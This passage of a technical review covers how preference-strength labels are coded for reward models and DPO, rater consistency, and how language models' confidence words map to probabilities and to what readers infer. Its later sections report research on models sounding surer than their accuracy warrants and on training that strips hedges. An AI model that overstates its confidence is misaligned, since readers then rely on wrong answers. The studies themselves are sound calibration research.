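| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8% | 78.1% | 80.7% |
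| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7% | 75.6% | 69.9% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% |

No method is consistently best. For Llama, margins scored 8 points higher than soft labels on one dataset and 3 points lower on the other. On HelpSteer2, soft labels did best for Zephyr and worst for Mistral, even though Zephyr is a retrained version of Mistral. Across two benchmarks, weights did best in five of the twelve comparisons, margins in four and soft labels in three.

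These comparisons didn't include binary labels, so they don't show whether any of the three methods was better than ignoring strength. Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning the thresholds between the words from the data instead of setting numbers by hand.

### Margins without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's reward is a constant, β, times the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to write it now than at the start of training. A developer can subtract a margin from the gap between two responses' rewards, as before.

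Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, used margins of 1, 2 and 3 with β set to 0.05. For a "slightly better" pair to reach its margin of 1, the logarithm of the odds between the two responses has to rise by 1 / 0.05 = 20, which multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million. Small changes to each token can produce this increase, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. If the preferred response has 365 tokens, about the typical length in their HelpSteer3 data, making each token about 6% more likely would be enough.

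The meaning of the margin therefore depends on β. Meta set β to 0.1 when it used DPO for Llama 3. At that setting, a margin of 1 would require the odds to rise by a factor of about 22,000. Copying the margins from one project to another without copying β changes how much the odds must rise for a "slightly better" response.

Khorasani and colleagues tested the methods by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3 and having a separate reward model compare its answers with those of a model trained by plain DPO. A win rate of 50% means the two models did equally well.

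| Method | Win rate, 400 prompts | Win rate, 800 other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Margins of 1, 2 and 3 | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Margins of 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25 | 55.5% | 52.8% |
| Soft labels | 48.9% | 45.8% |
| Margins of 1, 2 and 3, adjusted for response length | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| The same, with a learned scale for each prompt | 68.0% | 65.3% |

Margins alone helped a little, but most of the improvement came from the other two changes. The learned scale adjusts how sensitive the loss is for each prompt. On AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. After an adjustment for length, however, the model with plain margins won 15.7% of the time, compared with 16.4% for plain DPO and 21.6% for the method in the last row.

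The first two rows use the same formula with different multipliers, 1 and 0.75. The larger multiplier did better here, but the smaller one did better with a 1-billion-parameter model, with win rates of 53.9% and 51.4% on the two sets of prompts, against 50.5% and 50.6% for the larger.

Khorasani and colleagues also varied the multiplier directly, using the 1-billion-parameter model, HelpSteer2 and a version of their method with learned scales. The win rates were 54.5% with a multiplier of 0.5, 60.3% with 1 and 54.2% with 1.5. The test had only 224 prompts, and each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the apparent peak at 1 may be due to chance. The researchers also fitted the learned scales with a multiplier of 1 and didn't refit them for the other two, which may have given 1 an advantage.

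The soft labels in the table came from a formula with an adjustable slope. The researchers tried four slopes and chose the steepest, which sets the targets for the three strengths at 90%, 98.8% and 99.9%. The shallowest would have set the target for "slightly better" at 57%. Tuning thus led to targets close to a plain yes or no, and the result was still no better than plain DPO.

A developer can also use margins when most of the data has no strength labels. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *LRHP*, scored about 3,000 pairs by hand on a four-point scale and trained a model to predict the scores of other pairs. Its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with human labels, where 1 would mean the same order. With these predicted margins, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a length-adjusted win rate of 45.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 44.7% for a method that used the same margin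 for every pair. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on knowing how strong each preference was.

### "Guessing", "probably" and "definitely"

The strength of a preference is different from the rater's confidence in it. A rater can be certain that one response is slightly better, or suspect that it is much better. *Llama 2* combined the two in its lowest option, "negligibly better/unsure", so a rater who saw almost no difference gave the same answer as one who saw a large difference but couldn't tell which response was right.

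Image researchers have collected people's confidence separately from their answers. Wah, Branson and colleagues released the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB) in 2011. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. People recorded whether each bird had features such as a hooked bill, and tagged each answer "definitely", "probably", "guessing" or "not visible".

The code that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues published with *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) includes a table that turns these tags into probabilities that the feature is present:

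| Tag | Rater marked the feature present | Rater marked it absent |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely | 1 | 0 |
| Probably | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Guessing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Not visible | 0 | 0 |

The value for "probably" matches the typical survey answer, but the other values are more doubtful. Coding every guess as 0.5 discards the rater's answer, although people who say they are guessing may still be right more than half the time. Coding "definitely" as 1 allows no chance that the rater is wrong. A bird's bill hidden behind a leaf is coded 0, the same as a bill that is definitely not hooked.

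Using this table for comparisons of AI responses would create another problem, because "probably better" would become a soft label of 0.75, the same as "slightly better" in the example from Afsharrad and colleagues. Training would push the reward model toward the same reward gap of 1.10 whether the rater was unsure about a large difference or sure about a small one.

*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) avoided the lookup table by asking raters for numbers. In the study, 248 people labeled small photographs of animals and vehicles. Each person gave a probability for the most likely category, and could add a second category with its own probability and mark others as impossible. Image classifiers trained on these labels performed about as well as classifiers trained on labels pooled from many more people, but each answer took considerably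 longer.

A developer who uses a model as the rater may not need verbal ratings at all. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* describes work by Lee and colleagues that used preference probabilities directly as soft labels. The developer then doesn't have to choose a number for "probably", but the labels are only as good as the model's calibration.

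## Do strength words mean the same across raters and occasions?

A developer who codes "much better" as 3 assumes that the phrase means the same thing from every rater and on every day. Few datasets can be used to check this, because most raters see each pair only once and many releases include only the combined verdict. The available evidence suggests that people repeat strong preferences more often than weak ones, but two raters can strongly prefer opposite responses.

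### The same rater, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, includes a small repeat test. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. They could rate one answer "much better" or "slightly better", or say the two were about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

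| First verdict | Preferred the same response again | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |

The ranges overlap, so the 15-point difference could be due to chance. The uncertainty is probably larger than the ranges show, because they were calculated as if the 75 comparisons were independent, when only ten people made them.

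In the test, people counted as consistent if they chose the same response again, even if they moved from "much better" to "slightly better". A move to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, so the 26% of strong preferences that didn't recur weren't necessarily reversals.

A developer could use rates like these to choose soft labels. If a rater picks a particular response with probability p each time, regardless of earlier choices, the chance of making the same choice twice is p² + (1 − p)². A repeat rate of 73.9% then implies a p of about 85%, and a rate of 58.6% implies about 71%. For comparison, Afsharrad and colleagues gave example soft labels of 95% for the strongest verdict and 75% for "slightly better". But the calculation from repeat rates ignores ties, rests on very little data and describes how consistent one person is, not how many people would agree.

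The researchers decided that the "slightly better" judgments were too inconsistent to use for testing their models. They dropped 382 of the 673 judgments that named a winner, which is a lot of data to discard based on 29 repeated comparisons. On the 291 strong preferences that remained, their reward model predicted the person's choice 72.8% of the time, about as often as people had repeated their own strong preferences.

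Two other repeat tests didn't use strength words, but they give some idea of how consistent raters are. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 people compared paintings, and each saw 30 pairs twice. They gave the same answer between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time, depending on the person. The second showing could come after only ten other pairs, so some people may have remembered their first answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI responses were, then scored some pairs again after a delay. They gave exactly the same score for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases.

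### Near-perfect agreement in HelpSteer3

Khorasani and colleagues used the HelpSteer3 data to test whether strength labels predict agreement between raters. For each pair of responses, they set aside one rater's verdict and averaged the strength codes of the others. They kept only the cases where the other raters all preferred the same response, then checked whether the set-aside rater preferred it too.

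| Average strength of the other raters' verdicts | Verdicts set aside | Preferred the same response |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 1.5) | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Middle (between 1.5 and 2.5) | 1,864 | 100% |
| High (2.5 to 3) | 2,065 | 100% |

Most of this agreement comes from how Wang and colleagues cleaned the data before releasing it. They kept the three verdicts that agreed most closely for each pair, then removed any pair whose three codes still differed by more than 2 points. On this scale, which has no zero, "slightly better" for one response (+1) and "slightly better" for the other (−1) are 2 points apart. Any stronger disagreement about the winner is at least 3 points apart, so the filter removed it.

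A dissenting verdict could therefore remain in the data after cleaning only if all three raters had said "slightly better". The other two raters' verdicts would then average 1, which puts the case in the low row. The cleaning guaranteed 100% agreement in the middle and high rows, so those figures aren't evidence that strong verdicts are more reliable.

The published figures also allow a better estimate for the low row. According to NVIDIA, the release contains up to three individual verdicts per pair, so the two remaining verdicts in this row can average only 1 or 1.5. The row's mean is 1.229, which implies that both other raters said "slightly better" in about 1,750 of the 3,236 cases. The roughly 118 dissents must all be among these cases, so agreement in them was about 93%. Even this overstates agreement among raters in general, because the cleaning had already removed every stronger dissent.

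Khorasani and colleagues warn that their results apply only where the other raters agree. They add that the test doesn't show that the strength labels are equally spaced, or that the labels work as measures of confidence.

### Agreement before cleaning

*HelpSteer2-Preference* used almost the same cleaning on an earlier dataset and measured the effect using a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw verdicts to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three most similar verdicts and dropped pairs with a wide spread, and to 0.878 after they also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero. This version of kappa penalizes disagreements by the square of their distance on the scale, so it also assumes equal steps between verdicts.

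Many dissenting verdicts reflect real differences in taste rather than mistakes, which weakens the case for cleaning them out. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets that kept them. In one, MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of responses and said whether their preferred response was significantly or only slightly better. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.268. In 11% of pairs, at least one rater significantly preferred the first response while another significantly preferred the second.

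In HelpSteer2, the other dataset, kappa was 0.389 and strong preferences conflicted in 15% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues derived these preference strengths from helpfulness ratings rather than words. They subtracted one response's rating from the other's and counted a difference of at least 2 points as a significant preference.

They also read a sample of the disputed pairs to find out why people disagreed. In MultiPref, the length or level of detail of the responses played a part in 38% of the disputes, and factual or other errors in 14%. Low agreement therefore doesn't by itself show that raters understand the words differently. Two raters can mean the same thing by "significantly better" and still use it for opposite responses, because one likes detail and the other likes brevity.

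### Twenty-five raters for each pair

With only three or four raters per pair, a developer can't see how opinions are distributed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 verdicts on each of 500 pairs. The raters recorded strong or weak preferences between two answers to an open-ended request, such as "Write a metaphor about time".

The researchers measured disagreement with entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same verdict and highest when people divide evenly among all the options. Most pairs of responses had entropy toward the high end. For some pairs, verdicts were spread almost evenly across the options, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. These requests have no correct answer, so raters would probably agree more about factual questions.

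A small panel can easily miss this kind of split. Suppose 12 of the 25 raters prefer one response and 13 prefer the other. Three raters picked at random would all choose the same response 22% of the time, and the dataset would then record a unanimous preference. Reward models often fail to reflect this disagreement too. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favored one response about as decisively on disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed, even when trained on every rater's verdict.

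Even with 25 verdicts on one pair, a researcher can't separate differences of opinion from differences in how people use the words. If ten people say they strongly prefer a response and ten say they weakly prefer it, the first ten may like it more or may use strong words more freely. To tell which, the researcher has to compare how the same people rate many pairs.

### How groups grade harm

Raters also use graded scales to judge how harmful an AI output is. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) studied whether demographic groups use the steps of such a scale the same way. Members of the public had rated AI-generated images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), while trained raters had followed guidelines to mark each image as safe or unsafe.

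The researchers call a group responsive to severity if its scores do two things. Unsafe images should generally get higher scores than safe ones, and each step up the scale should make it more likely that an image is unsafe. A group can do well on one and badly on the other, as in this invented example:

| Score the group gave | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1: share of these images that trained raters called unsafe | 5% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 85% |
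| Group 2: share of these images that trained raters called unsafe | 5% | 40% | 38% | 41% | 85% |

Both groups' extreme scores are informative. But trained raters are hardly any more likely to call an image unsafe when Group 2 gives it a 3 than when Group 2 gives it a 1. A developer who codes the scores as 0 to 4 would still treat the 3 as three times as harmful as the 1.

Mishra and colleagues measure the ordering by taking every pair of scores and calculating how far the unsafe share at the higher score exceeds the largest unsafe share at or below the lower score. They add up these differences and divide by the highest possible total, which is 6 on this scale. The result is 0.67 for Group 1 and 0.53 for Group 2.

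In the real data, when the researchers compared each group with the trained raters, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest ordering results, although these groups separated safe from unsafe images about as well as others. When the researchers compared each group with the rest of the public instead, Black groups had the lowest results on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's overall judgment may overlook harms that marginalized groups notice, while the trained raters' guidelines may cover those harms. A low result therefore doesn't mean a group rated carelessly, and the researchers say developers shouldn't use the measures to exclude anyone.

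A high result doesn't show that the steps between scores are equal, either. A group could use 2, 3 and 4 interchangeably and still get a perfect 1 if the images it scored 0 or 1 were never unsafe and the images it scored 2, 3 or 4 always were.

### When one rater's words count for more

Differences in how raters use strength words can affect training even when the raters agree about the responses. Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, compare the same four pairs. They prefer the same response in each pair and have the same impression of how large the difference is, on a private scale from 0 to 10. But Ana says "much better" for any difference of 3 or more, while Ben says it only for differences of 9 or more.

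| Difference both raters see | Ana's verdict and code | Ben's verdict and code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slightly better (1) | Slightly better (1) |
| 3 | Much better (3) | Slightly better (1) |
| 5 | Much better (3) | Slightly better (1) |
| 7 | Much better (3) | Better (2) |

If the developer ignores strength, the two raters have equal influence. If the developer multiplies the loss by the codes, Ana's verdicts add up to 10 and Ben's to 5, so Ana has two-thirds of the influence. If the developer uses the codes as margins, Ana's share of the push to widen the reward gaps grows during training:

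| Reward gap on all four pairs | Ana's share of the push | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 46% |
| 2 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 79% | 21% |

This imbalance matters most when the raters disagree. Suppose each sees a difference of 5 in a fifth pair, but in opposite directions. Ana calls one response "much better" and Ben calls the other "slightly better". If the reward model is trained on only these two verdicts, ignoring strength produces a tie. With the codes as weights, the model predicts that 75% of people would prefer Ana's choice, and with margins it predicts 73%, even though Ana's opinion was no stronger than Ben's.

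The same thing could happen between whole groups of raters. The HelpSteer3 contractor whose raters gave fewer strong verdicts handled all the multilingual pairs, while the other contractor handled the general, science and coding pairs. If the first contractor's raters were only in the habit of choosing strong words less often, using the codes as margins or weights would give the multilingual pairs too little influence.

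Strength words seem to indicate which preferences are more dependable. The repeat test suggests this, and Llama 2's reward model predicted "significantly better" verdicts far more accurately than weaker ones. These results support ranking the words by strength, but none of the studies shows that the steps between the words are equal, or that one rater's "much better" matches another's. A more direct test of whether the words are comparable would have many raters judge the same pairs twice and record the full verdict each time.

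## What do language models mean by "likely", and what do readers take from it?

When a chatbot calls its answer "likely" to be right, the word can correspond to three different numbers. Suppose the chatbot replies "70%" when asked what "likely" means. The answers it calls "likely" are correct 55% of the time, and readers infer a 75% chance that they are correct.

In this example, the model defines "likely" much as people do and is still overconfident when it uses the word. A developer can fix the score by recording each "likely" as 55%, but readers never see the developer's lexicon, so they still infer 75%.

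### Asking models for a number

Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, eleven expressions from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each model ten times for the probability that each expression describes. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do, and they nearly matched the human values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

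The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. The models may be using the higher of the word's two common readings.

The models also treated opposites more symmetrically than people do:

| Pair of expressions | Models' averages add up to | People's averages add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, unlikely | 96 | 85 |
| Probable, improbable | 91 | 84 |
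| Very likely, very unlikely | 96 | 93 |
| Certain, impossible | 100 | 98 |

The totals are higher because the models gave higher numbers than people to both the positive and the negative words. The increase was about 2 percentage points larger for negative words, but this difference was at the edge of statistical significance in one test (p = 0.05) and not significant in another (p = 0.067). It also wasn't significant when the models had to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues call the difference suggestive.

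They warn that a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may infer a lower risk than the model intended. That would follow only if the model, when it writes, uses such words for the same probabilities it gives when asked what they mean, and this test doesn't show that it does.

Asking for an explanation usually made each model more consistent with itself but increased the differences between models. It also caused some odd mistakes. For example, GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, sometimes judged how likely the prompt's text was to appear in ordinary writing, and so gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%.

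### From number to word and back

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models are consistent when they turn numbers into probability words and back. They gave a model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. If a model turns 72 into "likely" and then reads "likely" as 70, the error is 2 points.

Some error is unavoidable because a model uses fewer words than there are numbers. A perfectly consistent model that only answered 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 would be off by 5 points on average, compared with 25 for a model that ignored the word and always answered 50.

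| Model | Average round-trip error (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 |

Four of the 19 models, all small, did worse than always answering 50. For Mistral 7B, the researchers couldn't distinguish the results from random pairing. Small models are cheap to run as raters, but a developer who wants one to read or write probability words should try this test first.

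A low error shows only that a model is consistent with itself. A model that described a 90% chance as "unlikely" and then converted "unlikely" back to 90% would have zero error.

### When the model has its own opinion

In that test, the words appeared on their own. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) instead put them in sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thinks this is. Ninety-four Americans and ten language models answered for 14 expressions. Seven of the models matched the typical human answers better than individual people did on average.

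The next experiment used statements that the models could check against their own knowledge, half of them true and half false. Whether a statement is true shouldn't affect the number, because the question is still what the speaker believes. But the six best models gave numbers that were 7 points lower on average for false statements, a much larger difference than people showed. The gap varied by word and reached 49.5 points for "possible".

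Another test, with 400 science statements, found significant gaps in nine of the ten models. All ten date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do better. The test by Petridis and colleagues doesn't show whether they do, because it included no statements that the models could rate as true or false.

When a model converts a rater's comments into labels, it may mix its own opinion into labels that should record only the rater's. For example, if a rater writes that a recommended dose is "possibly safe" but the model rates the dose as dangerous, the model may record a lower probability of safety than the rater meant.

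### How often "fairly certain" is right

Another way to give a phrase a number is to count how often the model is right when it uses the phrase, regardless of the phrase's dictionary meaning. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, did this for seven models on seven sets of questions. If 80% of the answers containing "fairly certain" were correct, they recorded 80% for that phrase, model and question set. They then used these values to predict accuracy on new questions.

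When the models used words, the average error was 8.2 percentage points on new questions from the set used to fit the words' values, and 17.7 points on questions from a different set. When the models stated a percentage instead, the error was 16.6 points. The same-set comparison gives words an advantage, because the researchers had fitted the words' values to that kind of question but hadn't adjusted the percentages.

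Answers given with the same phrase were more often correct on question sets where the model was more accurate overall, so "fairly certain" implied a lower chance of being right on hard questions than on easy ones. Even the ranking of phrases by accuracy changed between sets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21. The more accurate models were more consistent, but a developer still can't count on values measured on trivia questions to hold for medical ones.

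### Fitting a lexicon to a model's record

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed VOCAL, a method that fits these values systematically. Their paper at the machine learning conference ICML, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, starts with a human lexicon of 115 phrases compiled from four earlier publications, in which "likely" is 0.655, "very likely" is 0.853 and "almost certain" is 0.92. The publications used different methods, which may explain oddities such as "quite probable" (0.60) having a lower value than "probable" (0.68).

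When an answer contains several phrases, its confidence is the average of their values. VOCAL keeps this rule but replaces the human values with ones that best predict whether the model's answers are correct. If c is the average for one answer, the loss is:

- −log(c) if the answer is right
- −log(1 − c) if the answer is wrong

When each answer contains only one phrase, the best value is simply the share of answers that were right. Rare phrases are a problem, because a phrase that appears once in a wrong answer would get a value of 0. VOCAL therefore adds a penalty when similar phrases have different values. This is an invented example:

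| Phrase | Right answers | Human lexicon | Best fit, no penalty | Best fit, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 12 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Almost certain | 18 of 20 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Virtually certain | 0 of 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.62 |

For "very likely", using the fitted value instead of the human one lowers the average loss from 0.86 to 0.67. The values in the last column come from adding 5 times the squared difference between the values of "almost certain" and "virtually certain" to the total loss. This term barely changes "almost certain", which is based on 20 answers, but raises "virtually certain" from 0 to 0.62.

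VOCAL measures the similarity of two phrases by the 3-grams (presumably three-letter sequences) they share. By that measure, "likely" is similar to "unlikely" and not at all similar to "probable", so the penalty can pull phrases with opposite meanings closer together.

### Did the fitted values work?

Duan and colleagues scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

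The human lexicon did better than guessing in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where the AUROC was 0.41 because answers that sounded surer were wrong more often than those that sounded less sure. AUROC depends on the order of the scores, so adjusting the numbers assigned to the words without changing their order would have done little to help. VOCAL raised the AUROC to about 0.6.

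The researchers also compared VOCAL with two measures calculated from the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens in a single answer:

| Questions and model | Sequence likelihood | Perplexity | VOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Trivia, Qwen2.5 72B | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Science exams, GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Science exams, Qwen2.5 72B | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
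| Hard math, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Hard math, Qwen2.5 72B | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

VOCAL did best in five of the six rows. It was often about as good as methods that sample several answers and check whether they agree, although some of those did better on trivia. But VOCAL learned from 300 questions per set with known answers, while the other methods needed none. The prompts also differed, because those in the VOCAL tests included a list of confidence phrases for the models to use.

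The calibration comparison used known answers to rescale every method's scores to match GPT-4o's accuracy. With the best rescaling, VOCAL's average error on three question sets was 2.8 points, compared with 3.6 for the next best method. Before rescaling, VOCAL's error was 13.1 points, slightly worse than several of the others.

The fitted values for individual words are much less convincing. For GPT-4o on science exams, VOCAL gave "very likely" a value of 0.355 and "likely" a value of 0.000. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical questions, it gave "likely" 0.997. Duan and colleagues take such differences as evidence that models and people mean different things by these words. But eight of the 23 phrases in the GPT-4o lexicon, including "because" and "can", have exactly the same value as "very likely". These identical values look more like a result of sparse data, or of when the fitting stopped, than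 a measure of what the words mean.

Averaging the values of the phrases in an answer also makes it harder to tell what each phrase means. If "I think" and "likely" always appear together, in answers that are right half the time, values of 1 and 0 fit exactly as well as 0.5 and 0.5, because both pairs average 0.5. A fitted lexicon can therefore help predict errors even if its entry for "likely" doesn't tell us what the model means by the word.

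### What readers infer

Readers don't have a lexicon or a record of the model's past answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 Americans to read a model's explanations for 40 answers each and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

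With the models' ordinary explanations, people generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones:

| Model and type of question | AUROC of the model's internal confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

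Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers chose many on which the models had low confidence, so only 50–63% of the answers were right. A reader with an accurate impression of how these models do on ordinary questions would have overestimated their accuracy on these. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

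In a second experiment, the researchers changed the wording and length of the explanations. People gave the highest estimates to "I am sure", lower ones to "I am somewhat sure", and the lowest to "I am not sure". Longer explanations also made people more confident. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest stated only the answer and how sure the model was. The extra text didn't help people spot errors, as their AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest.

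The gap between readers and models narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this from the second experiment by keeping only the judgments in which "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" happened to match that confidence. No participant saw a full set of matched explanations. In the multiple-choice tests, matching the wording didn't make people's own answers more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, even when they had reason to doubt the model's.

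Readers also disagree about what a given sentence conveys. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected five confidence ratings for each of 10,000 sentences written by models. They note that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably be read as either 30% or 70%. To build a test set, they kept only the ratings close to the average for each level of confidence, about a quarter of the 50,000. A small model they trained to convert sentences into numbers had a typical error of about 7 points, compared with 14 for GPT-5. Its error would be larger for an individual reader, because filtering the ratings had removed most of the disagreement.

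*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) keeps some of the disagreement over what a phrase means by giving each phrase a distribution of values instead of one number. Each distribution is fitted to up to 180 scores, but the scores come from models given human ratings as a guide. Belem and colleagues found that models' answers vary less than people's, so these distributions may be too narrow.

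### Do percentages work better than words?

When a model's confidence is given as a number, such as "80%", there are no words to convert. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual ways to convert words into numbers: looking up the numbers people assign to them, fitting numbers to a small set of checked answers, or having another model judge the phrase in context. It warns that stated confidence, whether in words or numbers, may reflect a learned style of speaking more than the model's knowledge.

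Models' stated percentages tend to cluster at a few high values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that this clustering persisted even during training that rewarded good calibration. Wrong answers rarely came with low confidence, so the training had few examples of that pairing to reward. An extra training stage beforehand roughly doubled the number of different confidence values the model tried for each question.

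One possible cause is the text that models learn from. Ulmer and colleagues found that when writers express confidence as a percentage, they favor certain numbers, such as 100 in newspapers and 50 in books. Models' verbal expressions of confidence can cluster too. Liu and colleagues found frequently used phrases that accompanied answers with less than 10% accuracy in only 4 of 49 combinations of model and question set, so the models had almost no common way of saying that an answer was probably wrong.

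In early research from 2023, Tian and colleagues found that, for models trained with human feedback, the confidence numbers the models stated were better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling answers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites two later studies that disagreed. In one, from 2024, token probabilities did better on less common questions. In the other, agreement among several sampled answers did better. The 2026 paper finds that which method does better can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same.

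In the largest comparison, a model's hedges were a better guide to whether it was right than its stated numbers or token probabilities. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on difficult multiple-choice questions and used Llama 4 Maverick to turn their hedges into scores. These scores were about 10% better than the next best method on both calibration and AUROC.

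That result depends on the judge, which the researchers had checked only in a small experiment. The judge tended to give low confidence to responses that ignored the instructions. Many of those responses were wrong, so small models looked better at expressing doubt than they were. The effect that Belem and colleagues found could also have raised the score. If the judge could recognize an answer as wrong, it may have assigned the hedge lower confidence, and part of the score would then reflect the judge's ability to recognize wrong answers.

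Tao, Yeh and colleagues used their small converter instead, so this is less of a concern. The results below are for models instructed to hedge when uncertain, tested on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Calibration error, words | Calibration error, percentages | AUROC, words | AUROC, percentages |
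|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20 | 49 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43 | 72 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43 | 68 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 33 | 36 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 29 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 43 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Words were clearly better for Claude Sonnet 4, and percentages were better for GPT-5. For GPT-5 mini on an easier set of questions, words had the lower calibration error (21 points against 32) but separated right answers from wrong ones less well (AUROC of 0.60 against 0.74). When the models weren't told to hedge, their words were usually much less informative. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC, for example, fell from 0.82 to 0.62. These models are all at least a year old, so the rankings may not apply to current ones.

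Models can learn to express confidence in words or numbers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trained some models to hedge in words and another to predict a number. The number matched the target confidence slightly better than the words did, possibly because it didn't have to be converted first.

The way a model is asked also affects the confidence it expresses. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) asked models for confidence from 0 to 1, from 0 to 10, or as one of 13 phrases, and found that their reports weren't very robust to the change of format, though larger models were more consistent. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions but assigned them different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen answering a monarch. The calibration of both words and numbers varied drastically between roles.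 A lexicon fitted to a model's answers in a neutral test could therefore be wrong when a user asks the model to play a role.

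## Does human feedback make models sound surer than they are?

Several researchers suspect that human feedback makes language models sound too sure. On this account, raters mark down answers that contain hedges, the reward model learns to do the same, and training then teaches the chat model to drop its hedges or state higher confidence. There is good evidence that reward models penalize hedges, but it is less clear that raters penalize them unfairly, or that the penalty is the main reason trained models sound so sure.

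A model can sound sure without saying "certainly". In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time, and about as often on plain ones such as "The answer is". When the reply opened with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Training that only deletes hedges would therefore make a model sound surer.

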